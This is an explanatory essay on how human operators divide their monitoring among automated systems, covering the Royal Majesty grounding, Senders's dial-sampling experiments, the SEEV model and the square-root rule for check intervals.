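# How human operators divide their monitoring among automated systems, and how overtrust is measured

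## Why operators must share out their attention

In supervisory control, a machine does the work and a person oversees it. A pilot sets the autopilot and watches it fly. A technician in a power station watches computers regulate the pumps and valves, and steps in when something looks wrong. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the record of a US National Research Council workshop, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) traced the name to an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general instructions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries.

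They described the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result to plan better. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing. In larger installations, one person working through one computer may oversee many subordinate control systems at once. Monitoring then becomes difficult because the number of systems can grow while there is still only one person to watch them.

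Human vision is sharp only in a small central region about two degrees across, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. An operator has to look directly at a dial to read it, and the figures on the next dial are then a blur. Close attention is limited in much the same way, since checking whether one number makes sense leaves little capacity for judging another. Instruments may also be in different rooms, and most supervisors have manual tasks too, such as keeping a log or answering the radio. Operators therefore monitor in a series of separate looks. Sheridan and Hennessy made the same point, that a supervisor's behaviour is intermittent because the supervisor cannot be aware of everything in the system at once.

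A sample, or check, is a single look at a system, or at the raw information behind its output, to learn its state. The sampling rate is how many times per hour (or minute, or day) the operator checks a given system. Between samples, the operator assumes that nothing has changed. A loud alarm can prompt an earlier check, which is why designers fit alarms, but an operator who waits for the alarm is assuming that it works.

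### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

At noon on 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. About 34 hours later it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The official account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

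The ship had two receivers for finding its position. One used GPS satellites and was accurate to within about 100 metres. The other, Loran-C, used radio signals from stations on land and became more accurate as the ship neared the American coast. The autopilot could steer by only one receiver at a time, and the crew chose GPS, as they normally had for three years. The navigator tested the equipment before departure and found it in "perfect" condition. At about 12:30 he compared the positions from the two receivers. They were within about a mile of each other, which was close to the difference he expected that far from the American coast.

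The GPS signal failed at 12:52 because the cable from the antenna on the bridge roof had begun to separate at its connector. Investigators never established why it separated, though the cable lay unsecured where crew members sometimes walked. They found no other damage to the cable, although retellings sometimes say it frayed. The signal returned at 13:09 but was lost permanently within three minutes.

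The receiver then switched automatically to dead reckoning, which starts from the last known position and adds the distance and direction travelled, using the ship's speed log and compass. Dead reckoning doesn't account for wind and sea pushing the ship sideways. In *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, Degani put the resulting error at about half a nautical mile for every hour of sailing.

The receiver gave only faint signs of the switch. It chirped like a wristwatch for one second in all, and then its small screen showed "SOL" (invalid satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) all the way to Nantucket. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat, and the installers had not connected it to an external alarm.

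Two further safeguards failed inside the autopilot. The GPS receiver marked its data as invalid, but the manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The autopilot also calculated its own dead-reckoning position, and would have sounded a loud alarm if this had differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But without satellites, the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings. The two positions therefore matched, and the alarm did not sound as the ship drifted west.

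The officer on watch still checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a paper chart, as the master required, and every plotted position lay on the intended track. But the coordinates came from the same GPS receiver that fed the autopilot and the map on the radar screen, so these checks could not reveal the error.

It is less clear how the officers used the Loran-C. The navigator testified that he checked it frequently, while the second officer said that he did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. By Degani's account, the ship was then some 14 miles off its route. His testimony is hard to reconcile with this, because the Loran-C receiver had shown no sign of malfunction and gave the correct position after the grounding. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been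 making deliberate cross-checks.

No one consulted the depth sounder either. Its alarm normally sounded when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but investigators found it set to zero, the harbour setting. The second officer could also have pressed a button to show the depth on his console. Either the alarm at its normal setting or the console display would have warned him, perhaps as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

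By the second evening there was evidence outside the window as well. At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the shipping lane to Boston. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck and was 15 miles from the right one. The second officer took over at 20:00 and set the radar to a range of six miles, too short to show Nantucket. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. He never saw the lane's second buoy but told the master that he had. He later testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The ship ran aground at 22:25. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7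 million.

### Too much trust, too few looks, or a reasonable routine?

The NTSB listed the watch officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge first among the probable causes. On this reading, the crew relied on the automation when they should have checked for themselves. The NTSB also named the cruise line's failure to train the officers, the design of the equipment and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act.

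But the NTSB also found reasons why the routine might have seemed sensible. The GPS had worked well for years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have concluded from this that a second source was unnecessary. Earlier signal losses had usually lasted a few minutes and usually set off the autopilot's alarm, so a silent alarm was fairly good evidence that the GPS was working. The officers came to depend on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, and stopped checking the status letters on the receiver. The NTSB considered relying on the alarm alone inappropriate, even if the officers did not know its limits.

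Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, objected to how such verdicts are reached. They retold the voyage from the crew's point of view, on the principle that people act reasonably given their knowledge, goals and limited resources. The receiver was behind a curtain, and the letters "DR" on it were about one-sixth the size of the coordinates. An officer who went there to read a position saw one displayed. No earlier loss of signal had been so sudden or so complete. Lützhöft and Dekker complained that the NTSB cited research showing that people monitor automation poorly, and then faulted this crew for doing so.

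This is persuasive for the ocean passage, but much less so for the last two hours, when a buoy had failed to appear, the lookouts were reporting lights that did not belong there, and a glance at the Loran-C would have revealed the error. Even so, "overreliance" implies some proper amount of reliance. The NTSB took its standard from good seamanship, which calls for at least two independent sources of position. That rule is sound, but it doesn't specify how often to compare them. The cruise line's own instructions required a position check at least every 30 minutes without specifying how to make one. The error grew by half a mile an hour and had passed ten miles by noon on the second day, so a single careful comparison then would have exposed it. Whether a crew should compare positions hourly, once a watch or once a day depends on how often a GPS receiver goes wrong without an alarm, and on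 how much harm an hour off course is likely to do.

### Failures, reliability and trust

What operators check matters as well as how often they check it. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers read the GPS coordinates at a respectable rate, about once an hour and more than 30 times in the voyage. But those readings were nearly worthless as checks on whether the GPS was working unless the reader also noticed two small letters on the display. If the NTSB is right, the officers almost never checked whether the position was correct.

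The word "failure" can also cause confusion. Suppose an engine overheats on average once in 100 hours, and an automatic monitor sounds an alarm in 99 of every 100 cases. The overheating is a fault in the plant, the engineers' word for the machinery under control. An automation failure happens only when the engine overheats and the monitor stays silent, about once in 10,000 hours. Reliability is the share of cases that the automation handles correctly, here 99 per cent. The failure rate is the average number of automation failures per hour or per case, here one per 10,000 hours. Both figures describe the same monitor, but the second sounds much more reassuring. On the *Royal Majesty*, the separated cable was the fault in the machinery. The automation failed when the autopilot kept steering by a bad position and the alarm that should have caught the error did not sound.

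Trust, reliance and missed failures also differ from one another. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the automation will do its job. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the automation's output, or the lack of an alarm, replace one's own checking, as the second officer did when he left the Loran-C unread. A missed failure is an outcome, which depends partly on luck.

Sheridan and Hennessy observed that an operator who distrusts a system may spend much extra time checking its lower-level functions, and that this depends on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of how well it actually performs. But a busy operator may also rely on a system they doubt because they have no time to check it. The grounding alone therefore doesn't show how much the officers trusted the GPS. Nor does it show that they were complacent until someone states a standard for checking, because complacency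 means checking less than such a standard requires.

### One operator and three systems

An invented case shows what such a standard has to take into account. One operator oversees three automated systems, A, B and C, and has other work to do. On average, A fails once in 100 hours, B once in 1,000 and C once in 10,000. Failures occur at random without an alarm, and each lasts until the operator next checks that system. A check takes 1 unit of time and attention from other work, and an unnoticed failure does harm equal to 200 units for every hour it lasts. For simplicity, a check always reveals a failure, although real checks are less reliable.

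Over 10,000 hours, a little more than a year of continuous running, the operator can expect about 100 failures of A, 10 of B and one of C. Checking C every hour would take 10,000 checks and cost 10,000 units to catch one failure. If the operator never checked C, a single failure would cost as much within 50 hours. The checking rate with the lowest cost is somewhere in between, and it differs for each of the three systems because their failure rates differ.

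If the operator checks C every eight hours and C fails a minute after a check, the loss is nearly 1,600 units by the next check. But over the 10,000 hours, checking every eight hours takes 1,250 checks, compared with 10,000 for hourly checking. This saves 8,750 units, more than five times the loss. An investigator who saw only the loss might well call the operator negligent.

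## Where operators look: the speed of a signal and other influences

Systems A, B and C gave no sign of trouble between checks. The first mathematical account of how people divide their looks dealt instead with instruments whose pointers move constantly, and it grew out of cockpit research. In 1950 the psychologist Paul Fitts and two co-workers published a study of where 40 pilots looked during instrument landings. They treated the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance to the flight, and designers later used the results to put the most-watched instruments in the middle of the panel. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) recounts an objection that the psychologist Neville Moray raised decades after the study. Pilots may look often at an instrument simply because its pointer moves fast. Fitts had not recorded what the instruments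 showed, so his data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### From the sampling theorem to eye movements

The bandwidth of a display is the highest frequency at which its value fluctuates, measured in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.5 Hz can swing up and back in two seconds but no faster. If a signal has bandwidth W, 2W evenly spaced readings per second are enough to rebuild all of it, including the parts between the readings. This result is the sampling theorem, which the engineer Claude Shannon made a foundation of communication theory in the 1940s.

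Suppose someone reads the 0.5 Hz pointer once every two seconds. Each reading may catch the swing at the same point, and the pointer will seem to be standing still. One reading per second, or two for each full swing, removes the ambiguity. (Strictly, the rate has to be slightly higher, since readings exactly one second apart could all fall where the pointer passes its midpoint.)

The American psychologist John Senders applied this to how people look at instruments in the 1950s. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966), a report for NASA, explains the reasoning. An observer who wants to know everything a pointer does must look at it at least 2W times per second, and must divide a limited amount of time among all the dials.

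For example, four dials with bandwidths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 Hz need 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 looks per second, or 1.7 in total. Senders and colleagues estimated from earlier studies of instrument reading that the average look takes 0.4 seconds, including the time the eye takes to travel. The four dials therefore occupy 68 per cent of the operator's time, and the 0.5 Hz dial alone takes 40 per cent.

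At 0.4 seconds a look, an operator can make at most 2.5 looks per second, and so is fully loaded when the bandwidths add up to 1.25 Hz. The four dials add up to 0.85 Hz. A fifth dial of 0.4 Hz would use up the remaining time exactly, and a faster one would force the operator to neglect something. Delays begin well before that point, though, because dials come due at irregular moments. An operator who is busy 68 per cent of the time will be looking elsewhere about two times in three when a dial comes due. Senders and colleagues proposed calculating the resulting delays with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

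They also predicted that each look would take K log₂(A/E) + C seconds, where A is the typical size of the pointer's swings, E is the error the observer can accept, C is the time taken to move the eye, and K is the time a person needs to take in one bit of information. Halving the acceptable error adds K seconds to every look. With K at 0.2 seconds, a value they thought reasonable, an operator who needed to read the 0.5 Hz dial twice as exactly would spend another fifth of every second on it. This part of the theory never got a fair test. The researchers tried to make some dials harder to read by removing most of the scale marks, but the students spent no longer on those dials than on the others.

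The theorem applies only loosely to eye movements. The standard way of reconstructing a signal uses readings from both before and after a given moment, so it works on a recording but not for an operator who has to know where the pointer is now. Most operators also don't need to follow the whole movement, only to know whether a value has left its safe range. Senders and colleagues called this check-reading, and conceded that their own experiments had set this task. Even so, 2W was a definite number to compare with behaviour, and Moray later used it as a benchmark for complacency.

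### The dial experiments

Senders first tested the idea in 1954. Five undergraduates watched four dials with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz, an hour a day for 30 days, and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. A film camera in the middle of the dials recorded their eyes. Eisma and colleagues report that the number of looks per second at a dial fitted 0.05 + 2.44W, where W is its bandwidth in Hz, with a correlation of 0.98. The theorem predicts a slope of 2. The students' pattern of looking was close to its final form within two or three hours, but they kept getting better at catching the crossings for about 20 hours.

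Ten years later, the experiments for NASA added slower dials. Five high-school students sat with their chins on rests in front of six ammeters arranged in two rows of three. The bandwidths ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz and added up to 1.20 Hz, just short of a full load. The students pressed a silent switch whenever a pointer passed 40 on a scale that ran to 50 on either side. The researchers promised them a bonus for accuracy but set the amounts at random.

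After each student had practiced for ten hours, the camera filmed them for about ten minutes at 12 frames per second. Two students were excluded, one because the fastest dial was not working during the filming and the other because the camera ran at the wrong speed. The table gives averages for the remaining three students, who made about 4,000 looks in total.

| Bandwidth of dial (Hz) | Looks per second the theorem requires | Looks per second, after correction |
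|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The faster a dial was, the more often the students looked at it, and their total of 2.6 looks per second was close to the 2.4 that the theorem requires. But they spread their looks too evenly. They looked at the slowest dial nearly four times as often as necessary, and at the fastest about one-seventh less often than necessary. The slope was 1.34.

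Senders and colleagues had several explanations. The theorem requires a look at the slowest dial only about every 17 seconds, and by then an observer may have forgotten the last reading. Forgetting adds to the uncertainty just as the pointer's movement does, so the observer looks again sooner. On the fast dials, an observer could see the pointer's speed and direction. Using speed as well as position halves the number of looks needed, from 2W per second to W.

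The signals were also suspect. The researchers had made them by adding many sine waves, which gave the pointers a slight pendulum swing that made them easier to predict. They therefore repeated the experiment with filtered electrical noise. The students called the new signals "much harder", and the time they spent looking away from the dials fell from about 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. By the time of the report, the researchers had analysed the films of two students. The slope for these two comes to about 1.5, and they still looked at the slowest dial more than four times as often as the theorem requires.

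The correction in the table accounts for repeated looks, because a film shows two looks in a row at the same dial as one long look. Senders and colleagues assumed that such repeats happen as often as their own theory predicts, which raised the count for the fastest dial from 0.49 to 0.82. The uncorrected counts give a slope of about 0.6, whereas the theory predicts about 1.2 when the invisible repeats are left out. Bandwidth predicts very well which dials get the most looks, but much less well how many more looks a fast dial gets than a slow one.

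### How the next look depends on the last

In *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020) distinguish three models in Senders's work of the rule an observer might follow from one look to the next: periodic, random constrained and conditional sampling.

Under periodic sampling, the operator looks at each dial at a fixed interval. In the four-dial example, the operator looks at the 0.5 Hz dial once a second and the 0.05 Hz dial once every ten seconds. Nobody could keep to this schedule for long, because it would eventually require looking at two dials at once.

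The random constrained model keeps the average look rates but drops the fixed schedule. Each look lands on a dial at random, with a probability equal to that dial's share of all looks. The 0.5 Hz dial gets 1.0 of the 1.7 looks per second, or 59 per cent, so 59 per cent of looks at it are followed by another look at the same dial. Consecutive looks at one dial appear on film as a single look, so a film would show only about 0.4 separate looks per second at a dial that the operator reads once a second. The same shares predict how often the eye moves between any two dials, and Senders and colleagues reported a good match with their films.

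Neither of these rules accounts for what the operator sees, even though an operator can safely leave a pointer for longer after seeing it in the middle of its range than after seeing it just short of the limit. Conditional sampling makes the wait depend on the last reading.

The mathematics takes only a few steps. Measure the last reading, Y, and the limit, L, from the signal's average, and let σ be the signal's standard deviation, a measure of how widely it swings. Let ρ be the correlation between the pointer's position now and its position some time later. It starts at 1 and fades towards 0 as time passes. The best forecast of the pointer's position is then ρY, and the standard deviation of the forecast error is σ√(1−ρ²). So the forecast drifts back towards the average while the uncertainty around it grows. The operator decides what chance of the pointer being over the limit is tolerable,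 and looks again when

ρY + nσ√(1−ρ²) = L

where n is the number of standard deviations that matches the tolerated chance. For a chance of 1 per cent, n is 2.33.

Suppose the limit is two standard deviations above the average, and the correlation fades exponentially with a time constant of ten seconds. An operator who tolerates a 1 per cent chance that the pointer is over the limit can wait 6.7 seconds before looking again if the pointer was last at its average. The wait falls to 1.3 seconds if the pointer was one standard deviation above average and 0.3 seconds if it was one and a half above. If the pointer was at the limit, the operator cannot look away.

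The straight line in Senders's data doesn't show which rule the students followed. All his dials had roughly the same spread and the same limit, and differed only in speed. Senders and colleagues pointed out that an operator who sampled conditionally would also have looked at them in proportion to bandwidth, so the result is weak evidence on whether anyone was rebuilding a signal. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to know what each pointer showed at the moment of each look, but the camera had recorded only the eyes.

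### The replication and the corner of the eye

Half a century later, Eisma and colleagues recorded both. They showed 86 university students seven 90-second videos of six dials with Senders's six bandwidths. The students pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a dashed line, and an eye tracker recorded their gaze 2,000 times per second.

The students looked at the dials in almost the same pattern that Senders had found. Across the six dials, the average number of glances per second and the share of time spent on each dial both correlated 0.99 with Senders's figures, and the average length of a glance correlated 0.76. The uncorrected slope was 0.61 in the first video that a student watched and 0.68 in the last, compared with Senders's average of 0.61 over several six-dial experiments. But the students responded within half a second to only about half of the crossings.

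From the first video, the students spent more time looking at the fast dials, even though they had practiced for only 20 seconds on a single dial. This was surprising because Senders had insisted that his theory covered only skilled observers who had learned how each signal behaved.

The pointer recordings suggested why, since students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the line as when it was 45 degrees away. They were also more likely to be looking when the pointer was moving fast. On the rare occasions when a slow dial's pointer moved quickly, students looked at it about as much as they looked at the fast dials. These results are strong evidence against periodic sampling and any other rule that ignores what the pointers are doing.

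It doesn't quite fit conditional sampling either. In Senders's version, the operator uses the last reading to decide when to look again. These students seemed to respond to how a pointer was moving at that moment, before they had looked at it. Eisma and colleagues suspected that they had noticed the movement in peripheral vision, which detects motion well but detail poorly.

Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested this. In half of the trials, 33 students saw the whole screen. In the other half, they saw it only through a round window, slightly larger than one dial, that followed their gaze. With the window, the slope of looks against bandwidth fell from 0.47 to 0.095, and the students caught 31.1 per cent of the crossings instead of 46.8 per cent. Their glances also became longer, and fast-moving pointers no longer attracted their gaze. Senders had tried to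 rule out the use of peripheral vision by spacing his dials widely and giving them thin pointers. But in a 1955 experiment, he and two co-workers had found that people could distinguish dial settings 45 degrees apart almost perfectly, even when the dial was 40 degrees away from their line of sight.

So beginners seem to look more at high-bandwidth dials in large part because they notice movement out of the corner of the eye. This is less certain for experts. The videos lasted one minute and the arrangement of the dials changed each time, so the students had almost no chance to learn which dial was which. Even with the window, they spent more of their time on the fast dials in the last 15 seconds of a video than in the first 15. Eisma and colleagues expected that many hours of practice with a single arrangement would make people depend less on peripheral vision, and they recommended testing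 this.

### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

The 2018 replication found that the layout of the dials also influenced where operators looked. The slope was 1.00 when the two fastest dials were in the middle column, but 0.44 when both were in corners, in the layout that required the most eye movement. The signals were equally fast in both layouts.

The SEEV model, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and co-workers introduced in 2003, combines these influences. The letters stand for four things that affect how likely an operator is to look at a display. Salience is how strongly the display stands out, as a flashing light does. Effort is the eye or head movement needed to look at it. Expectancy is how often the operator expects to find something new there, and it takes the place of Senders's bandwidth. Value is how much the information matters, or how serious it would be to miss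 it.

In the model's simplest form, the analyst scores each display on salience, expectancy, value and effort, then adds the first three scores and subtracts the fourth. A display's share of the total across all displays is its predicted share of looks. The following invented example from a waterworks gives all four terms equal weight.

| Display | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Total | Share of looks |
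|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump pressure | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 50% |
| Reservoir level | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| Chlorine level | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 30% |

Chlorine matters most, but its display hardly changes and hangs on a side wall, so it gets fewer looks than the pump gauge, which changes often. If the manager moves the display next to the pump gauge, its effort score drops to 0, its total rises to 5, and its share of looks rises to 42 per cent, although chlorine is no more important than before. Expectancy and value are reasons why an operator should look at something, whereas salience and effort only affect whether the operator does. Based on expectancy and value alone, the chlorine display should have had 42 per cent of the looks from the start, so its position on the side wall was depriving it of more than a quarter of the looks it should have had.

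Each term has experimental support. Eisma and colleagues describe three small experiments by Fleetwood, with five participants each, in which people's glances at a dial depended on its bandwidth, the points they could earn on it, flashing, and a delay before they could see it. NASA has built SEEV into its design software, MIDAS, where it directs the gaze of a simulated operator (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2009). The program lets designers try out a control room or cockpit before it is built.

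Predicting what pilots fail to notice is a more demanding test. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) gathered 35 studies of how often pilots missed events and compared the results with the predictions of an extended model, N-SEEV (the N is for "noticing"). The model uses SEEV to estimate where a pilot is probably looking. It then estimates the chance that the pilot notices an event from how conspicuous and expected the event is and how far it lies from the point of gaze. The predicted and actual miss rates correlated 0.72, which is respectable for lapses of attention but leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

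In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues tested a related model of how people switch between whole tasks. More than 50 participants divided their time between moving a simulated robotic arm and managing a spacecraft's air supply. When an autopilot moved the arm, they looked at the arm less, even though they still had to control its speed and watch for hazards.

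The model accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in looking across eight conditions. But the researchers had asked participants to rate the tasks afterwards, and had dropped priority from the formula because it had played little part. They had also expected people to avoid difficult tasks, but people spent longer on them, so the researchers reversed the sign of the difficulty term. The revised formula describes those eight conditions well, but a new experiment would be needed to show that it can predict where people look.

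SEEV leaves similar freedom to the analyst, who has to choose the scores. Eisma and colleagues noted that the terms also overlap. A fast pointer is more conspicuous than a slow one, and people may assume it is more important too. When an operator looks often at a busy dial, expectancy, salience and value may all contribute, and the gaze record alone won't show which of them did.

### Looking as learned behaviour

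In *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation Under Uncertainty*, Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta (2021) object that SEEV depends on experts' rules of thumb for expectancy and value. Their model learns where to look through practice. It simulates a driver who has to find an item on a screen inside the car while staying in lane.

One part of the model steers, another searches the screen one item at a time, and a third, the supervisor, controls which of the two uses the eyes. The model can still steer while the eyes are on the screen, but its estimate of the car's position in the lane becomes steadily less certain, and does so faster at high speed. The search stops while the eyes are on the road, and each switch between the two also takes time.

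The model is rewarded when it finds the item and penalised when it strays from the lane. The supervisor learns the value of each switch through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and increasingly chooses those that have earned rewards. Nobody programs in how long a glance should last. The resulting behaviour is close to optimal for a driver with human limits, who can see only one thing clearly at a time and needs time to move the eyes.

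Jokinen and colleagues compared the model with people in a driving simulator. Both adapted to the speed of the car and the difficulty of the search, and the model's predictions fitted the human results for lane-keeping and for glances at the screen. The model can also explain dangerous driving without assuming that the driver is careless. Learning produces long glances away from the road if the reward for finding the item is high enough, or if the driver underestimates how quickly the car drifts.

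This approach improves on a table of scores because the length and timing of glances come out of the task itself. The researchers still have to set values, though, by deciding how bad it is to leave the lane compared with how good it is to find the item, and a different choice would produce a different "optimal" driver. The simulated driver also learns the consequences of long glances by drifting out of lane thousands of times in training, whereas an operator whose automation has never failed has had no chance to learn them from experience.

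### Systems that sit still until they fail

Almost all of this evidence comes from displays that keep changing, but much automation doesn't give its operator such a display. A status light may stay green for months and then turn red or, worse, stay green when it shouldn't. The bandwidth of such a light is hard to define. As long as the light doesn't change, its bandwidth is zero, and the theorem requires no looks at all. But the change from green to red is a sudden jump, which contains fluctuations of every frequency, so no finite rate of looking would be enough to reconstruct it exactly.

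The failure rate cannot take the place of bandwidth, because the theorem concerns how fast something changes and leaves out the loss from missing a change. For system C, two looks per expected failure would mean one every 5,000 hours, and a failure would then last 2,500 hours on average before the operator found it. The loss would be half a million units, compared with 1,250 units for checks every eight hours.

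The speed of the process behind the display is a more sensible guide to monitoring, but it covers only half of the problem. The *Royal Majesty* drifted slowly, which affected how long a GPS failure could safely go unnoticed but not how likely the GPS was to fail.

People do look less often at a dial that has stopped moving, as the student with the dead dial showed by accident. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and nine times in the third. By the tenth minute she had stopped looking at it, and Senders and colleagues found that she had divided the spare time fairly evenly among the other five dials. This is the right response to a pointer that will never move again. But a still pointer looks the same whether the plant is steady or the instrument has broken, and she had no way to tell which it was during those ten minutes.

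The same researchers tried replacing one moving pointer with a signal that showed only whether the value was over the limit, which is closer to a status light. After correction for repeats, four of the students looked at it between 0.13 and 0.21 times per second, and the fifth looked 0.46 times per second. A continuous pointer gives some warning as it nears the limit. Without that warning, an observer could reasonably look more often, because a crossing may come at any moment, or less often, because there is so little to read.

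The results on peripheral vision make motionless displays more worrying. If people look at the right dial largely because they notice movement in the corner of the eye, they lose that help when an automated system fails without moving anything. The dial experiments therefore probably overstate how well the same people would divide their looks among systems that fail this way.

One idea from Senders's work does carry over, which is that an operator should look again when the chance that something has gone wrong reaches a set threshold. For system C, the chance of a failure since the last check reaches 1 per cent after about 100 hours. As Senders and colleagues recognised, whether 1 per cent is a sensible threshold depends on how much time and effort a look takes and how much harm a missed failure does, and neither can be worked out from bandwidth.

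## How often a system that rarely fails should be checked

An operator who checks a system again when the chance of a failure reaches 1 per cent needs a reason to choose that threshold over 5 or 0.1 per cent. In the 1960s, researchers began to justify such thresholds by assigning numerical penalties to checking and to not checking.

### What a look costs and what it is worth

Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist, treated the instruments in a cockpit as a queue. A pilot can read only one at a time, so looking at one delays looking at the others. Baron and Kleinman (1968), in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, summarised his model, in which each instrument has a safety limit, such as a minimum altitude, and a penalty for passing it. While the pilot looks elsewhere, the reading may drift, and the chance that it has passed the limit grows. A look takes about a third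 of a second and removes the uncertainty about one instrument. The pilot chooses the look that leaves the least total risk.

Carbonell calculated the risk of ignoring an instrument as C × P/(1 − P), where P is the probability that the aircraft has strayed beyond the instrument's limit and C is the cost of straying. Suppose flying too low has a cost of 10 and a 5 per cent chance of having happened, while straying off heading has a cost of 1 and a 30 per cent chance. The risks are 0.53 and 0.43, so the pilot reads the altimeter first. Once the pilot knows the altitude, heading carries the higher risk and is checked next. Dividing by 1 − P makes the risk climb steeply when P is high. If the chance of being off heading reached 95 per cent, its risk would be 19, so the pilot eventually checks even an instrument with a low cost.

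This queue was too complicated to solve with equations, so Carbonell simulated it on a computer. The simulated pilot checked the instruments at regular intervals only when the task was relaxed and the readings varied little. The checks became irregular when the flying was harder, which Baron and Kleinman thought agreed well with the behaviour of real pilots. The model also closely matched tests with pilots in a flight simulator, although the analyst has to choose the costs and can choose ones that fit the data.

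In Carbonell's model, the only downside of looking at one instrument is that the pilot can't look at another at the same time. The model can therefore be used to rank the instruments, but not to determine when the pilot would do better to stop checking them and do other work.

Working out how often a supervisor should look requires assigning a penalty to each look, as Sheridan (1970) did in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*. In his model, the supervisor adjusts the controls after each look, using the best information available, and leaves them alone until the next. Sheridan calculated how long to wait between looks using preposterior analysis, which estimates the value of a look in advance by averaging over everything it might reveal.

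Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, explained the trade-off in how often a supervisor should check a process. A fresh reading lets the supervisor set the controls to suit the process, but it becomes less useful as the process changes. Checking less often takes less effort over time, but the supervisor then acts on older information.

A simplified version shows why there is a best interval between looks. Suppose that good control is worth 10 units a minute just after a look, that this value falls by 0.5 units with each minute that passes, and that each look subtracts 4 units. With T minutes between looks, the average gain per minute is 10 − 0.25T − 4/T. This is highest when the operator looks every four minutes, which gives 8 units a minute, compared with 5.75 for looking every minute and 7.1 for looking every ten minutes.

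In 1971, Sheridan and Rouse compared people's choices with the optimal strategy. Participants predicted a randomly fluctuating signal at their own pace, and they tended to avoid long intervals even when those were best. Moray attributed the shortfall to people using too little of the available information in their predictions. Sheridan and Rouse also looked for the task settings under which each person's choices would have been closest to optimal. This is useful because someone who seems to look too often may be solving a slightly different problem from the one the experimenter intended.

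Baron and Kleinman went further and modelled an operator who steers as well as looks. Their operator tries to minimise the average over time of three things added together:

(errors)² × their importance + (control movements)² × their effort + the cost of looking

They assumed that a trained operator does this about as well as human limits allow. The limits are a reaction delay and random error in every reading, which is larger for what the operator sees from the corner of the eye. The operator combines the imperfect readings into a running best estimate of what the vehicle is doing and uses it to steer.

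Their main result is that the best pattern of looks depends on the steering, but the best way to steer, given the best estimate, is the same whatever the pattern of looks. Looking depends on steering because a mistaken reading matters only if it leads to a bad control movement. If two dials are equally uncertain, the operator should favour the one where a mistake would disturb the vehicle more.

Baron and Kleinman worked through an example with two displays and a loss of 0.1 seconds whenever the eyes moved between them. With identical displays, the best cycle took about 1.1 seconds, with 0.45 seconds on each display and 0.2 seconds in transit. If one display showed a less stable system, the operator did best to spend more time on that display. When the difference in stability was large enough, the operator did best to look only at the less stable system and follow the other with peripheral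 vision. They attached no significance to the numbers, because they had no comparable experiment to check them against.

### Failures that last until someone finds them

Carbonell, Sheridan, and Baron and Kleinman all considered values that keep changing. Systems A, B and C from the earlier example don't change until they fail, so checking them is useful only because it may reveal a failure. This makes it simpler to calculate how often to check them.

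Let c be the cost of a check, r the failure rate per hour, k the harm from each hour of an unnoticed failure, and T the number of hours between checks. Checking costs c/T per hour. A failure can begin at any moment between two checks with equal likelihood, so on average it lasts T/2 hours before the operator finds it, and does kT/2 units of harm. With r failures per hour, the total cost per hour is

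c/T + rkT/2

Longer intervals reduce the cost of checking and increase the harm. If the two amounts are multiplied together, the answer is crk/2 at every interval, and two numbers with a fixed product have their smallest sum when they are equal. Setting c/T equal to rkT/2 gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/(rk))

This is the square-root rule. Maintenance engineers use it to schedule tests of standby equipment such as emergency generators, whose failures nobody notices until the power goes out. Sheridan's problem also reduces to this rule when the value of a reading falls steadily, as in the simplified version above.

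With the earlier costs of 1 unit for a check and 200 for each hour of an unnoticed failure, the rule gives these results:

| System | Average time between failures | Best interval between checks | Chance of a failure between checks | Average length of a failure | Total cost over 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 hours | 1 hour | 1% | 30 minutes | 20,000 |
| B | 1,000 hours | 3.2 hours | 0.3% | 1.6 hours | 6,300 |
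| C | 10,000 hours | 10 hours | 0.1% | 5 hours | 2,000 |

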